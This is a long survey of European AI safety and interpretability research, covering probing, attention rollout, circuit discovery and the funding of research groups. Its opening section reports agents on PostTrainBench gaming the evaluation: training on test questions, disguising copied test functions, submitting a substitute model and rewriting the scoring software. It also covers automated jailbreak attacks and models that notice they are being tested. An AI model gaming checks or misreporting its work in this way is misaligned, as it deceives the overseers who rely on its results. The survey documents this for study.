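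### Agents that broke the rules

PostTrainBench prohibited agents from training on the test questions, submitting a different model or altering the scoring. A language model checked each agent's code for violations, and an agent that had cheated got the base model's score for that run.

This judge flagged 23 violations by five agents in a later batch. Some agents loaded the test questions as training data. Claude Opus 4.6 once added a suffix to the names of copied test functions, which made them look new. After failing to train one model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the company's finished version and stated in the code that it was doing so.

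Another case looks more like forgetting. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote after two and a half hours that it must not use OpenAI's interface to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the model could still process.

They also argue that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. The judge may also have missed violations or flagged runs that had none.

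These agents pursued a goal their developers had set in a way the developers had forbidden, even though nobody had attacked them or told them to cheat. This makes the finding one of the clearest alignment results from the Tübingen groups.

### A rule about methods that scale

On his home page, Andriushchenko writes that his group studies only methods that are "general and scale with intelligence and compute", which would exclude a safety measure that needs redesigning for each new model. He takes the idea from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay arguing that general methods that use more computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge.

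In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code improve existing algorithms for attacking language models whose weights the attacker has. Against an open model built to screen requests, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 40% of requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, compared with at most 10% for existing algorithms. They succeeded every time against Meta SecAlign, a model designed to resist prompt injection that Nasr and colleagues also broke, compared with 56% of the time for the best earlier algorithm. A better agent should find better attacks with no change to the method. Attacks suit this approach because every attempt gets a score, which isn't true of most safety research.

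PostTrainBench fits less well. The task is general, because the agents get no starter code and can use any method. But Rank and colleagues expect to replace the tests and base models as agents improve, and to release harder versions. The ten-hour limit is also tied to current agents, many of which stopped after two or three hours. When the researchers allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before ten hours.

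The safeguards against cheating fit the rule worst. In early versions, one agent rewrote the scoring software and another downloaded a finished model, so the researchers added instructions and a judge. They then had to add another instruction forbidding the use of OpenAI's interface for anything except scoring. They made each of these changes in response to something an agent had already done. The judge might improve as language models do, but so will the agents it checks, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the judge may share the agents' blind spots.

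A measurement probably can't obey the rule completely, since any fixed test eventually becomes too easy. The rule may be better suited to training methods and defences. It also doesn't address who benefits. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that other researchers have built to raise scores on PostTrainBench, and adds a collection of tasks for training models to do this work better. A safety group built the benchmark to track a risk, and the benchmark is now also helping to speed up that risk.

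The same skills can be used for safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, work for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and jailbreaks. The strongest methods reduced the problems significantly and mostly preserved the models' general ability.

### Models that notice a test

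All of these studies assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. For example, AgentHarm's tools return invented search results, and a capable agent might realise that no real person is involved. It could then get a misleading score, either by refusing because it expects graders to be watching or by complying because nothing real is at stake.

COMPASS lists this kind of situational awareness among its topics. Abdelnabi had already worked on it at Microsoft with Ahmed Salem, in their 2025 paper *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. Linear control here means finding a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to awareness of being tested, and pushing the activations along or against it. This lets researchers compare the same model's responses to the same request with more and less of that awareness. Donnelly, one of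 Abdelnabi's doctoral students, is now working on the subject too.

Researchers in Tübingen also study the AI monitors that developers use to supervise untrusted agents, and they recommend testing these monitors with adaptive attacks as well.

### Hagendorff's group in Stuttgart

Thilo Hagendorff leads a group at the University of Stuttgart's Interchange Forum for Reflecting on Intelligent Systems. His research questions overlap heavily with those in Tübingen. His *Exploring AI Safety Research* lists deception, resistance to being shut down, and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test). His three example projects are about jailbreaking, evaluation awareness, and introspection (what models can report about themselves).

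Hagendorff's approach is closer to behavioural research and ethics than to the security work that Hein, Geiping and Andriushchenko come from. In the jailbreaking project, a reasoning model plans its own conversation and has ten turns to talk another model into giving a forbidden answer. Hagendorff contrasts this with the usual methods, such as optimised strings and automated refinement, which he calls complicated. Panfilov and colleagues gave attackers of varying ability procedures that other researchers had designed. Hagendorff's attackers start with little more than a goal, which is closer to how an ordinary user would ask a reasoning model for help.

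For Hagendorff, the problems of AI safety also include AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests of their own that people should respect. AI welfare is an unusual subject for a security lab, though Andriushchenko also mentions rights for agents in his slides, among the social questions he expects advanced AI to raise.

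## Dutch and Belgian research on how language models work inside

Hagendorff studies language models mostly through what they write, whereas researchers in Amsterdam, Groningen and Tilburg look at what happens inside them. Many of these researchers came from computational linguistics. Linguists already had detailed theories of how sentences are built. When neural networks began to handle language well without being taught grammar, the researchers wanted to know whether the networks had learned anything like the structure these theories describe.

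Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University founded the BlackboxNLP workshop with Tal Linzen, who was then at Johns Hopkins University. It first met in Brussels in 2018 and has become a regular venue for work on the internals of language models. Jelle Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam, who publishes as Willem Zuidema, leads InDeep, a consortium funded by the Dutch Research Council that links the Amsterdam, Groningen and Tilburg groups.

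### Reading information out of a network

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small networks to solve sums written as sentences, such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))". The network reads one word at a time and updates an internal state of only 15 numbers. Their best network of this kind also handled longer sums than it had seen in training.

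A person could solve such a sum from left to right in two ways. The recursive method works out each bracket separately and stores the results for later. The cumulative method keeps a running total and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. After the word "three" in the example, the recursive method holds −1, which is 2 − 3, while the cumulative method already holds 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3.

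The researchers then trained a simple second model, called a diagnostic classifier, to take the network's state after each word and predict the number that one of the methods would hold. On 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative method's values and 0.52 with the recursive method's. The network therefore seems to keep something like a running total. However, the match was poor for sums that nest to the right, which should be easy for the cumulative method, and the total read from the network changed gradually where the method's total would jump.

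Researchers now usually call such classifiers probes. A probe is trained to predict labels from a network's activations, and its accuracy is supposed to show how well the activations represent the labels. The accuracy can be misleading because the probe may be powerful enough to learn the task by itself, or it may find information that the network contains but never uses.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) shows that the accuracy of a probe, a classifier trained on a language model's internal representations, can be a misleading measure of what the model represents. Voita and Titov both worked at the universities of Edinburgh and Amsterdam. They used a control task by Hewitt and Liang, which gives every word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. A language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe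 that predicts them must have memorised them. On the bottom layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the probe was right 93.7% of the time on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random ones. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that ELMo represents the random labels better than the real ones.

Voita and Titov instead measured how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on the blocks sent so far, and the better it predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block needs:

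L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block | their activations)

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probe's probability after i blocks.

In an example with four possible labels and 40 words, the labels for the first ten words take 2 bits each, or 20 bits, because the probe has learned nothing yet. If the probe then gives each correct label in the next ten a probability of 50%, these take 1 bit each. If it gives 90% for the last 20, they take about 3 bits altogether. The total is about 33 bits, compared with 80 without a probe. A probe that has to memorise random labels learns more slowly and needs more bits, even if it gets most of them right in the end.

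| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bottom) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

The random labels always needed more bits, even though accuracy was higher on them in eight of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried on the bottom layer. Code length still does not address the second problem, because a network may not use information that is easy to read from it.

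### Following attention through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer updates every token's representation by mixing in the representations of other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much comes from each. These weights are easy to plot, so people began to treat them as explanations. But a token's representation in a higher layer already contains information from many other tokens. A high weight on the word "cabinets" may therefore reflect information from other words that was mixed into its representation in an earlier layer.

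Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traced the weights back to the original words with a method called attention rollout. Each layer also adds its result to what was already there, so a token keeps part of its own earlier representation. They account for this by averaging the attention weights W with the identity matrix I, in which every token attends only to itself, and then multiply the matrices of successive layers:

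A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout(layer l) = A(layer l) × rollout(layer l − 1)

Take a model with two layers that reads "key … cabinets" and has to choose between "is" and "are". A summary token at the end gives the answer. Suppose these are its weights after the averaging:

| Token and layer | From "key" | From "cabinets" | From the summary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key", layer 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "cabinets", layer 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
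| Summary token, layer 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Summary token, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Information from "key" can reach the summary token's final representation along three paths. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives (0.1 × 1.0) + (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.41. The same calculation for "cabinets" gives 0.29. The raw attention weights in layer 2, before the averaging, rank the two words the other way, with 0.2 for "key" and 0.8 for "cabinets".

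Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from a word to the final representation. In the example, the flow is 0.8 for "key" and 0.5 for "cabinets". The values need not add up to 1, and they tend to be more evenly spread.

They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. For comparison, they blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the model's answer changed. In the top layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But on a pretrained model adapted to judge sentiment, no method had a correlation above 0.14 with a different measure of word importance, based on gradients.

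Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it gives the same map whichever answer one wants to explain. Models that write text can't look ahead, which gives early words more weight, and Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this. Even so, other researchers adopted both methods for image models, according to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023).

### Removing words

A more direct way to find out which words matter is to remove as many as possible without changing the answer. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues show why this can mislead in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020). They trained a network to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, deleting everything but a single 8 leaves it unchanged. But the network must have counted both digits to be right on nearly every test sequence. Concluding that only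 the remaining 8 mattered is a mistake they call hindsight bias.

Their method, DiffMask, trains small classifiers that read the network's activations up to a given layer and predict which words it could do without. They replace these words with a learned filler, which turns the input x into a masked input x̂, and run the network again. Training looks for the mask that solves:

minimise (number of words kept), subject to D(f(x), f(x̂)) ≤ m

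D measures how much the answer on the masked input differs from the original answer, and m is the tolerance. Each classifier receives only the activations up to its layer, so it can drop a word only if those activations already indicate that the word is unnecessary. In the counting task, the classifier at the input layer kept every digit, while the one a layer higher kept only the 8s and 1s.

The counting network was simple enough for the researchers to establish which activations it relied on. DiffMask's divergence from this correct answer was 0.00, compared with 0.27 for exhaustive deletion and 0.18 to 0.27 for three other methods. The researchers then used DiffMask on Google's language model BERT. A 24-layer version had to find where the Denver Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, and DiffMask could discard the name of the team's hotel only after 13 to 16 layers.

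The exact test was possible only because the network was tiny. De Cao and colleagues showed that BERT's performance held up when DiffMask removed words, but nobody has a list of the words BERT actually used.

### Explaining text as a model writes it

Unlike a classifier, which gives a single answer, a translation system produces one word at a time, and each new word depends on the source sentence and the words already written. Explaining its output therefore takes a table showing how much each earlier word contributed to each new one. The *Inseq* (2023) toolkit, which Gabriele Sarti and Arianna Bisazza of Groningen worked on as part of InDeep, uses existing attribution methods to compute such tables for translation, dialogue and code.

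These tables get large, and most of what they contain is unremarkable. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) therefore look first for the translated words that depend on context. For example, when "Where is the key? It is on the table." is translated into German, "it" has to become "er" because the German word for key is masculine. Their method, PECoRe, compares the model's output with and without the first sentence to identify "er" as context-dependent. It then traces "er" back to the words in the first sentence that account for it, which should include "key". If it traces "er" to "where" instead, the model may have chosen the right pronoun for the wrong reason.

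Sarti and colleagues compared PECoRe's results with words that people had marked as relevant. This shows whether an explanation is plausible, but a model might use different words than a person would.

### Relevance propagation and the dispute about faithfulness

The best-known German method follows the calculation backwards. Klaus-Robert Müller, Wojciech Samek and four colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015. It starts with the score for one answer and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed:

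Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ wₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is its weight to unit j in the next layer, and R is relevance. If one unit contributes 4 and another contributes 2 to a score of 6, their relevances are 4 and 2. The procedure repeats layer by layer until it has distributed the whole score over the input. Large contributions that nearly cancel out produce relevances much larger than the score. For example, contributions of 10 and −9 give a score of 1 but relevances of 10 and −9. Researchers use modified rules to dampen this effect.

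Unlike rollout, relevance propagation goes through every part of the network and explains a particular answer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combined it with gradients and attention weights to produce separate maps for different classes. The paper also criticised Abnar and Zuidema for comparing rollout only with raw attention and not testing it on benchmarks with relevance labels from outside the model.

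All of these maps are open to the objection that they may not reflect the model's computation. Jain and Wallace raised it against attention in their 2019 paper "Attention is not Explanation". De Cao and colleagues extend it to methods like relevance propagation, which can't guarantee that the network ignores words with low scores. For example, a map that highlights "dreadful" in a hostile film review is plausible to a human reader, but it isn't faithful if the model relied on the director's name.

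Abnar and Zuidema accept that attention is not an explanation and offer their maps as a diagnostic tool that relies on simplifying assumptions. Wiegreffe and Pinter, among others, replied to Jain and Wallace that attention can still be informative. De Cao and colleagues responded by testing a method where the correct explanation is known. None of these replies shows that a particular map of a large model is faithful. Showing that requires changing the parts of the model that supposedly matter and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected.

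### A circuit for "greater than"

Michael Hanna, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, studied the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with Liu and Variengien in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). They gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined its predictions for the next two digits. For this example, the score was the total probability of all years after 32 minus the total probability of all other years. The model scored 81.7% on average.

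The researchers wanted to find the circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task. The candidates were the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and its 12 MLPs, which process each position separately. For every sentence, they made a copy in which the war begins in 1701. They then gave one component input from the altered sentence along a chosen path, while the rest of the model received the original. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, so the score falls if that component matters to the task.

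The researchers found a circuit made up of a few attention heads and the last four MLPs. They tested it by giving some parts of the model the original sentence and the rest an altered version.

| Parts that received the original sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 81.7% |
| Only the circuit | 72.7% |
| Everything except the circuit | −36.6% |

The circuit by itself recovers about 89% of the score, and without it the model assigns more probability to wrong years than to correct ones. The attention heads find the start year and pass it on, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. In the one MLP that the researchers examined closely, the ten most important neurons together roughly perform the comparison, though no single neuron does so alone.

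In the activations, the years also lay in order along a curve. The evidence that this structure explains how the model compares numbers is weak. When the researchers removed the year information detectable with a linear probe in the heads' output, the score fell only to 64.7%, so the model could largely do without that information, at least in that form.

The circuit also explains some mistakes. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a year after 1732. It also uses much the same circuit to complete a price range, and the circuit alone recovers 88.9% of the model's performance on that task. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and real arithmetic. They studied one simple task in a small, old model.

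### Finding circuits faster

Even this small model has 32,491 connections between its components, and testing each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all their effects at once from gradients. For each connection, it multiplies the difference between the altered and original activations by the slope of the loss:

score = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is the original activation, z′ the altered one and L the loss, which rises as the model gets worse at the task. The estimate fails where the slope is zero. Suppose the loss is 1 − z when z is below 1, and zero otherwise. If z is 2 and z′ is 0, the alteration raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP scores the connection zero and discards it.

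Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the slope over several points between the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. With five points in the example, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slope is −1 at two of them and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the difference of −2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. The full method, EAP-IG, blends the inputs to the whole model, and five steps were enough in practice.

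They judged a circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on the original inputs, and b′ is its score on the altered ones. For example, if the full model scores 80% on the original inputs and −40% on the altered ones, and the circuit scores 62%, the circuit's faithfulness is 102/120, or 0.85. They looked for circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 that use 1–2% of the connections.

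EAP-IG did as well as EAP or better on all six tasks. It improved faithfulness by about 0.1 in small circuits on the greater-than task, and by at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country. The gap was widest in subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections, because EAP had missed a connection near the input that everything else depended on. But on a task that involves working out who received a gift, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits found by testing connections separately, which is slow, quickly passed 0.8.

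Earlier papers had often judged a new method by how much its circuits overlapped with ones found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that this can be misleading. The circuits for capitals and for categories (diamonds are gems) had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

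The handmade circuits may also be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) treats the greater-than circuit as correct and measures its own results against it. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) warns that its results aren't directly comparable with that circuit, because it kept all the MLPs and Hanna and colleagues had removed most of them.

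### Circuit tracing since 2025

A circuit made of heads and MLPs shows where something happens but often not what it is, because one component can do many unrelated jobs. Newer work replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a wider substitute that learns to give the same output using only a few active features at a time. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the training objective:

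loss = ‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises any difference between the transcoder's output x̂ and the MLP's, and the second penalises active features z. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "a year" or "a city in Texas".

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that finds circuits of features inside language models, draws them and lets researchers test them. Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as fellows at Anthropic, and the team presented it at BlackboxNLP. The method is also available on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring how language models work inside.

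*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes how the researchers build such a circuit for a single prompt. They swap in the transcoders and add an error term for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. They hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the remaining calculation linear, so they can work out exactly how much one feature contributes directly to another. They keep the 4,096 most influential features and then trim the circuit until it retains 80% of the features' influence and 95% of the connections' influence.

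The contributions are exact only for this substitute model. If the error term is large, much of the real computation stays unexplained. Because attention is held fixed, the circuit also can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) covers an extension to attention. In a fellowship proposal, Hanna lists other weaknesses: the transcoders are expensive to train, the methods are technically complex, and the field has no standard way to evaluate the results.

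Hanna has also applied feature circuits to the linguists' original questions. In 2025, he and Aaron Mueller used them to study how models process ambiguous sentences such as "While Anna cooked the soup boiled over", which readers at first take to mean that Anna cooked the soup.

### Belgium

Belgian groups more often study a model's inputs and outputs, or simpler kinds of model. At the University of Antwerp, David Martens explained decisions about documents by finding the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. This can help someone challenge a decision, but like other deletion methods, it doesn't show how the model reached it. At the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Andres Algaba, Vincent Ginis and colleagues found that when language models suggest references for a paper, they favour heavily cited work even more than human authors do.

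At KU Leuven, Laurens Devos, Wannes Meert and Jesse Davis work on verifying tree ensembles, which add up the results of many decision trees and remain common in banking and industry. For example, one tree might add 1 point to a loan application if the applicant's income is above €30,000 and subtract 2 otherwise, while another adds 3 points if the income is below €20,000 and subtracts 1 otherwise. Adding the best result of each tree gives 4 points, but nobody's income is both above €30,000 and below €20,000, so the highest possible score is 1.

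Interval bounds for neural networks have the same flaw, because they combine values that can't occur together. With trees, a program can check which combinations are possible and find the exact answer, although the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of trees. The Leuven method searches the most promising combinations first and gives upper and lower bounds that get closer together the longer it runs.

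Tijl De Bie's group at Ghent University studied the political leanings of language models. In a 2024 study, Maarten Buyl, De Bie and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe thousands of political figures. Each model then rated how favourably its own descriptions portrayed the people, without being asked directly for its political views. The ratings differed between Western and Chinese models, and the same model could rate a person differently in English and in Chinese.

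The differences might come from the training texts, the developers' later adjustments or both, and the outputs alone can't show which. Because the same model was both author and judge, a bias in its judgement could also affect the ratings. The Amsterdam methods could in principle help find where a political leaning arises inside a model, but a political opinion is much harder to define as a task than "a year later than 32".

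## Public money, private grants and computing power

A machine learning security group in Zurich or Tübingen usually has several sources of funding. Its institution uses mostly government money to pay the group leader and provide the building. The group leader competes for grants to hire doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and may join a consortium that divides an EU grant among dozens of members. Some groups also receive money from American foundations.

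### Core funding

The Swiss government funds ETH Zurich and EPFL through the ETH Domain, a group of six federal institutions. The federal budget for 2026, the Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung's *Voranschlag 2026 mit IAFP 2027–2029*, gives the domain CHF 2,580.6 million for teaching and research. A Swiss franc is worth slightly more than a euro. The ETH Board, which oversees the domain, planned to give ETH Zurich CHF 1,250.2 million and EPFL CHF 655.3 million for their basic work. These sums cover every subject from architecture to physics. The government sets strategic goals for four years at a time, but it doesn't decide which computer scientists get the money.

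The board's plan also includes CHF 5 million, about 0.2% of the total, for the Swiss AI Initiative, under which ETH Zurich and EPFL develop open models. Other money comes from competitive grants, companies and donors. In 2023 the ETH Domain received CHF 2,730 million from the federal government and CHF 1,237 million in third-party funding, according to the ETH Board's *2023 Annual Report*.

Core funding is steadier than grants, but governments can still cut it. In its 2025 budget, the Swiss government made a one-off cut of CHF 100 million to the ETH Domain's funding and expected the domain to cover the gap from its reserves. The 2026 budget also included a planned drop to CHF 2,447.6 million in 2027, partly because the government wanted users, such as students, to pay more, and partly because it was moving money to the buildings budget. In Swissinfo's *ETH Zurich president refutes Federal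 Council's claim on financial reserves*, ETH Zurich's president, Joël Mesot, disputes that reserves can absorb the cuts. Swissinfo also reports that ETH Zurich and EPFL tripled their fees for foreign students in 2025, to CHF 2,190 a semester.

Parliament has since passed only about 60% of the savings package behind these plans. In April 2026 the government announced further cuts because the 2027 budget still had a gap of CHF 600 million, according to *Bundesrat kündigt Sparmassnahmen nach EP27 an* (2026) by economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation. The domain's final 2027 figure may therefore differ from the plan.

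In Germany, the federal government pays about 90% of the core funding of Helmholtz centres such as CISPA, and the host state pays the rest. The federal and state governments share the Max Planck Society's core funding about equally. Universities can also compete for a cluster of excellence, a seven-year award to a large group of researchers working on one subject. The University of Tübingen has one on machine learning in science.

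The ELLIS Institute Tübingen gets most of its cash funding from a private foundation. The institute belongs to Cyber Valley, a regional AI research network. Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead* reports that the Hector Foundation, set up by SAP co-founder Hans-Werner Hector and his wife, will give the institute €100 million over ten years. The state of Baden-Württemberg adds €25 million and provides the building and administration. Cyber Valley says this arrangement gives researchers the greatest possible freedom.

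The institute's neighbours receive more public money. The Tübingen AI Center gets €10 million a year in federal and state funding (India Education Diary, *University Of Tübingen Establishes National AI Center With A Symposium*). Baden-Württemberg had put more than €370 million into Cyber Valley by June 2024 (idw, 2024). Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi hold posts at several of these institutions, so it is hard to calculate how much public money their groups receive.

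### Grants to one researcher

A European Research Council (ERC) grant goes to one researcher for a project of their own choosing. Franziska Boenisch's grant at CISPA, for example, is worth about €1.5 million over five years. She told idw that it would let her build a team devoted entirely to data protection in AI models. The ERC accepts researchers of any nationality, but the project must be based in Europe.

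National research councils run similar schemes. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) awarded CHF 1.2 billion in 2025, according to its *An investment for the economy and society* (2026). Of this, CHF 716 million went to project funding, which lets experienced researchers choose their own topics. The SNSF approved 30% of proposals for this scheme, down from 36% in 2024.

Competition for Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) grants will probably get harder. The government planned to cut the foundation's funding by 10% from 2027 to 2029, but Parliament halved the cut. The SNSF will still lose about CHF 200 million over the three years, and it expects the government to cut at least another 1% in 2027. The SNSF has paused or ended several schemes and limited how many proposals each person may submit and how much they may request. These limits will stay despite the smaller cut, according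 to EPFL's *SNSF and Innosuisse Fundings Reduced by 5% Instead of Planned 10%*.

A national council can also fund groups that work together, as the Dutch Research Council does with InDeep.

American foundations have also become a source of funding. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports both Tramèr and Andriushchenko through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. Tramèr's project is to design guardrails against prompt injection and a formal programming framework to standardise them, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr*. Andriushchenko's group has $1 million from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Fellowships from Open Philanthropy and Google had earlier helped pay for his doctorate at EPFL, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Maksym Andriushchenko*.

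These foundations choose the problem area before they choose the researchers, whereas the ERC has no preferred subject. A foundation may therefore be more receptive to alignment proposals than an ERC panel that also judges proposals on databases and computer graphics. But a foundation can also lose interest in a subject without having to justify the change to a parliament.

### What each member of ELSA got

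The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) spreads its funding across a consortium that had 26 members when it started in September 2022. They included CISPA (the coordinator), ETH Zurich, EPFL, the Max Planck Society, the University of Cagliari and companies such as NVIDIA. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) reports about €7.5 million from the EU and €2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland for an initial three years.

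The European Commission later extended ELSA by 12 months, to the end of August 2026. Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, announces the extra year without mentioning extra money. By then, ELSA had also given 12 start-ups and small companies €60,000 each, or €720,000 in total. The table is based on the assumption of no new money and an equal split of the budget among members.

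| Grant | Calculation | Per recipient per year |
|---|---|---|
| ELSA, as first planned | €10 million ÷ 26 members ÷ 3 years | €128,000 |
| ELSA, over four years | €10 million ÷ 26 members ÷ 4 years | €96,000 |
| ELSA, without the money for start-ups | €9.28 million ÷ 26 members ÷ 4 years | €89,000 |
| Boenisch's ERC grant | €1.5 million ÷ 1 researcher ÷ 5 years | €300,000 |

Some of ELSA's budget also went on travel, events and administration. Members probably didn't get equal shares, since a coordinator usually gets more. But even a member with twice the average would have had less per year than Boenisch has for one project. The average is roughly the cost of employing one junior researcher, though some members are entire universities.

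ELSA's members had produced more than 120 publications by February 2024, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, and over 220 by June 2025, according to Engel. Dividing €10 million by 220 gives about €45,000 a paper, which is implausibly low. The 220 are papers that acknowledge ELSA, and authors usually acknowledge every grant that helped, so other funders probably paid for much of the same work.

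The better argument for ELSA is that it brought together people who would otherwise have worked apart. In *ELSA*, a set of slides about the network, Angelov gives examples of papers written by researchers at different sites. One describes a 2024 competition in attacking and defending language models, whose organisers included Tramèr and Debenedetti from ETH Zurich, Fritz and Schönherr from CISPA, and Abdelnabi. She had taken her doctorate at CISPA, so some of the organisers already knew each other well, and they might have held the competition without ELSA. Angelov also lists more than 60 software tools, a benchmarking platform, and advice to the EU's AI Office.

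In their report on the period to February 2024, ELSA's members asked for at least one more year. CISPA announced the extension on 17 June 2025, about ten weeks before the original end date. The members may have known earlier, but a group that paid a postdoctoral researcher with ELSA money could hardly have promised the researcher another year much before the announcement.

Fifteen more institutions joined ELSA in September 2025, when it had 11 months left. Engel (2025), in *15 research institutions and universities join ELSA*, describes the benefits as research connections and the exchange of ideas, and again mentions no new money. ELSA held its last general assembly in Saarbrücken in May 2026.

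### What came after ELSA

The largest related project began before ELSA ended. ELLIOT has €25 million from the EU for 30 organisations in 12 countries and runs from July 2025 to June 2029, according to ELLIS's *New EU Project ELLIOT Aims to Advance Multimodal Generalist Foundation Models* (2025). Divided equally, that is about €208,000 per organisation per year, twice as much as in ELSA. But while ELSA was entirely about security, ELLIOT's purpose is to build open models that learn from video, images, text, sensor signals and satellite data. Fritz is one of its principal investigators, and CISPA says his contribution includes security and fairness.

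Angelov's slides list several other possibilities, none of which would simply renew ELSA. ELLE, a proposal to the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which funds researchers' training, had reached negotiations. Another EU bid was under review, and a proposal to the German research ministry was still in preparation. The slides also list a European Frontier AI Initiative, both as a body that ELSA people advise and as a future activity, but give no budget for it.

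Larger sums depend on the EU's next research programme. In July 2025, the European Commission proposed €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, compared with about €95 billion for Horizon Europe, the current seven-year programme. The proposal links collaborative projects closely to a new fund for European competitiveness. This link might help security research if the EU regards secure AI as something European companies can sell, but it might hurt research on problems without a near-term market.

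### Switzerland's exclusion and return

Switzerland lost its place in Horizon Europe in 2021, after talks with the EU on a broader agreement broke down. Swiss researchers could still join many projects, but they could not coordinate them or receive EU money directly. The Swiss government paid for their part instead, as Informat.ro reports.

CORDIS lists ETH Zurich and EPFL among ELSA's seven "partners" from Switzerland and the United Kingdom, separately from CISPA and the 18 participants. If the seven shared the €2.5 million equally, each would have had about €119,000 a year over the first three years, compared with €132,000 for each of the other 19. Exclusion seems to have cost these labs little money in this case, and they mainly lost the chance to lead such a project. The loss was greater for ERC grants, because researchers in Switzerland could no longer hold them directly.

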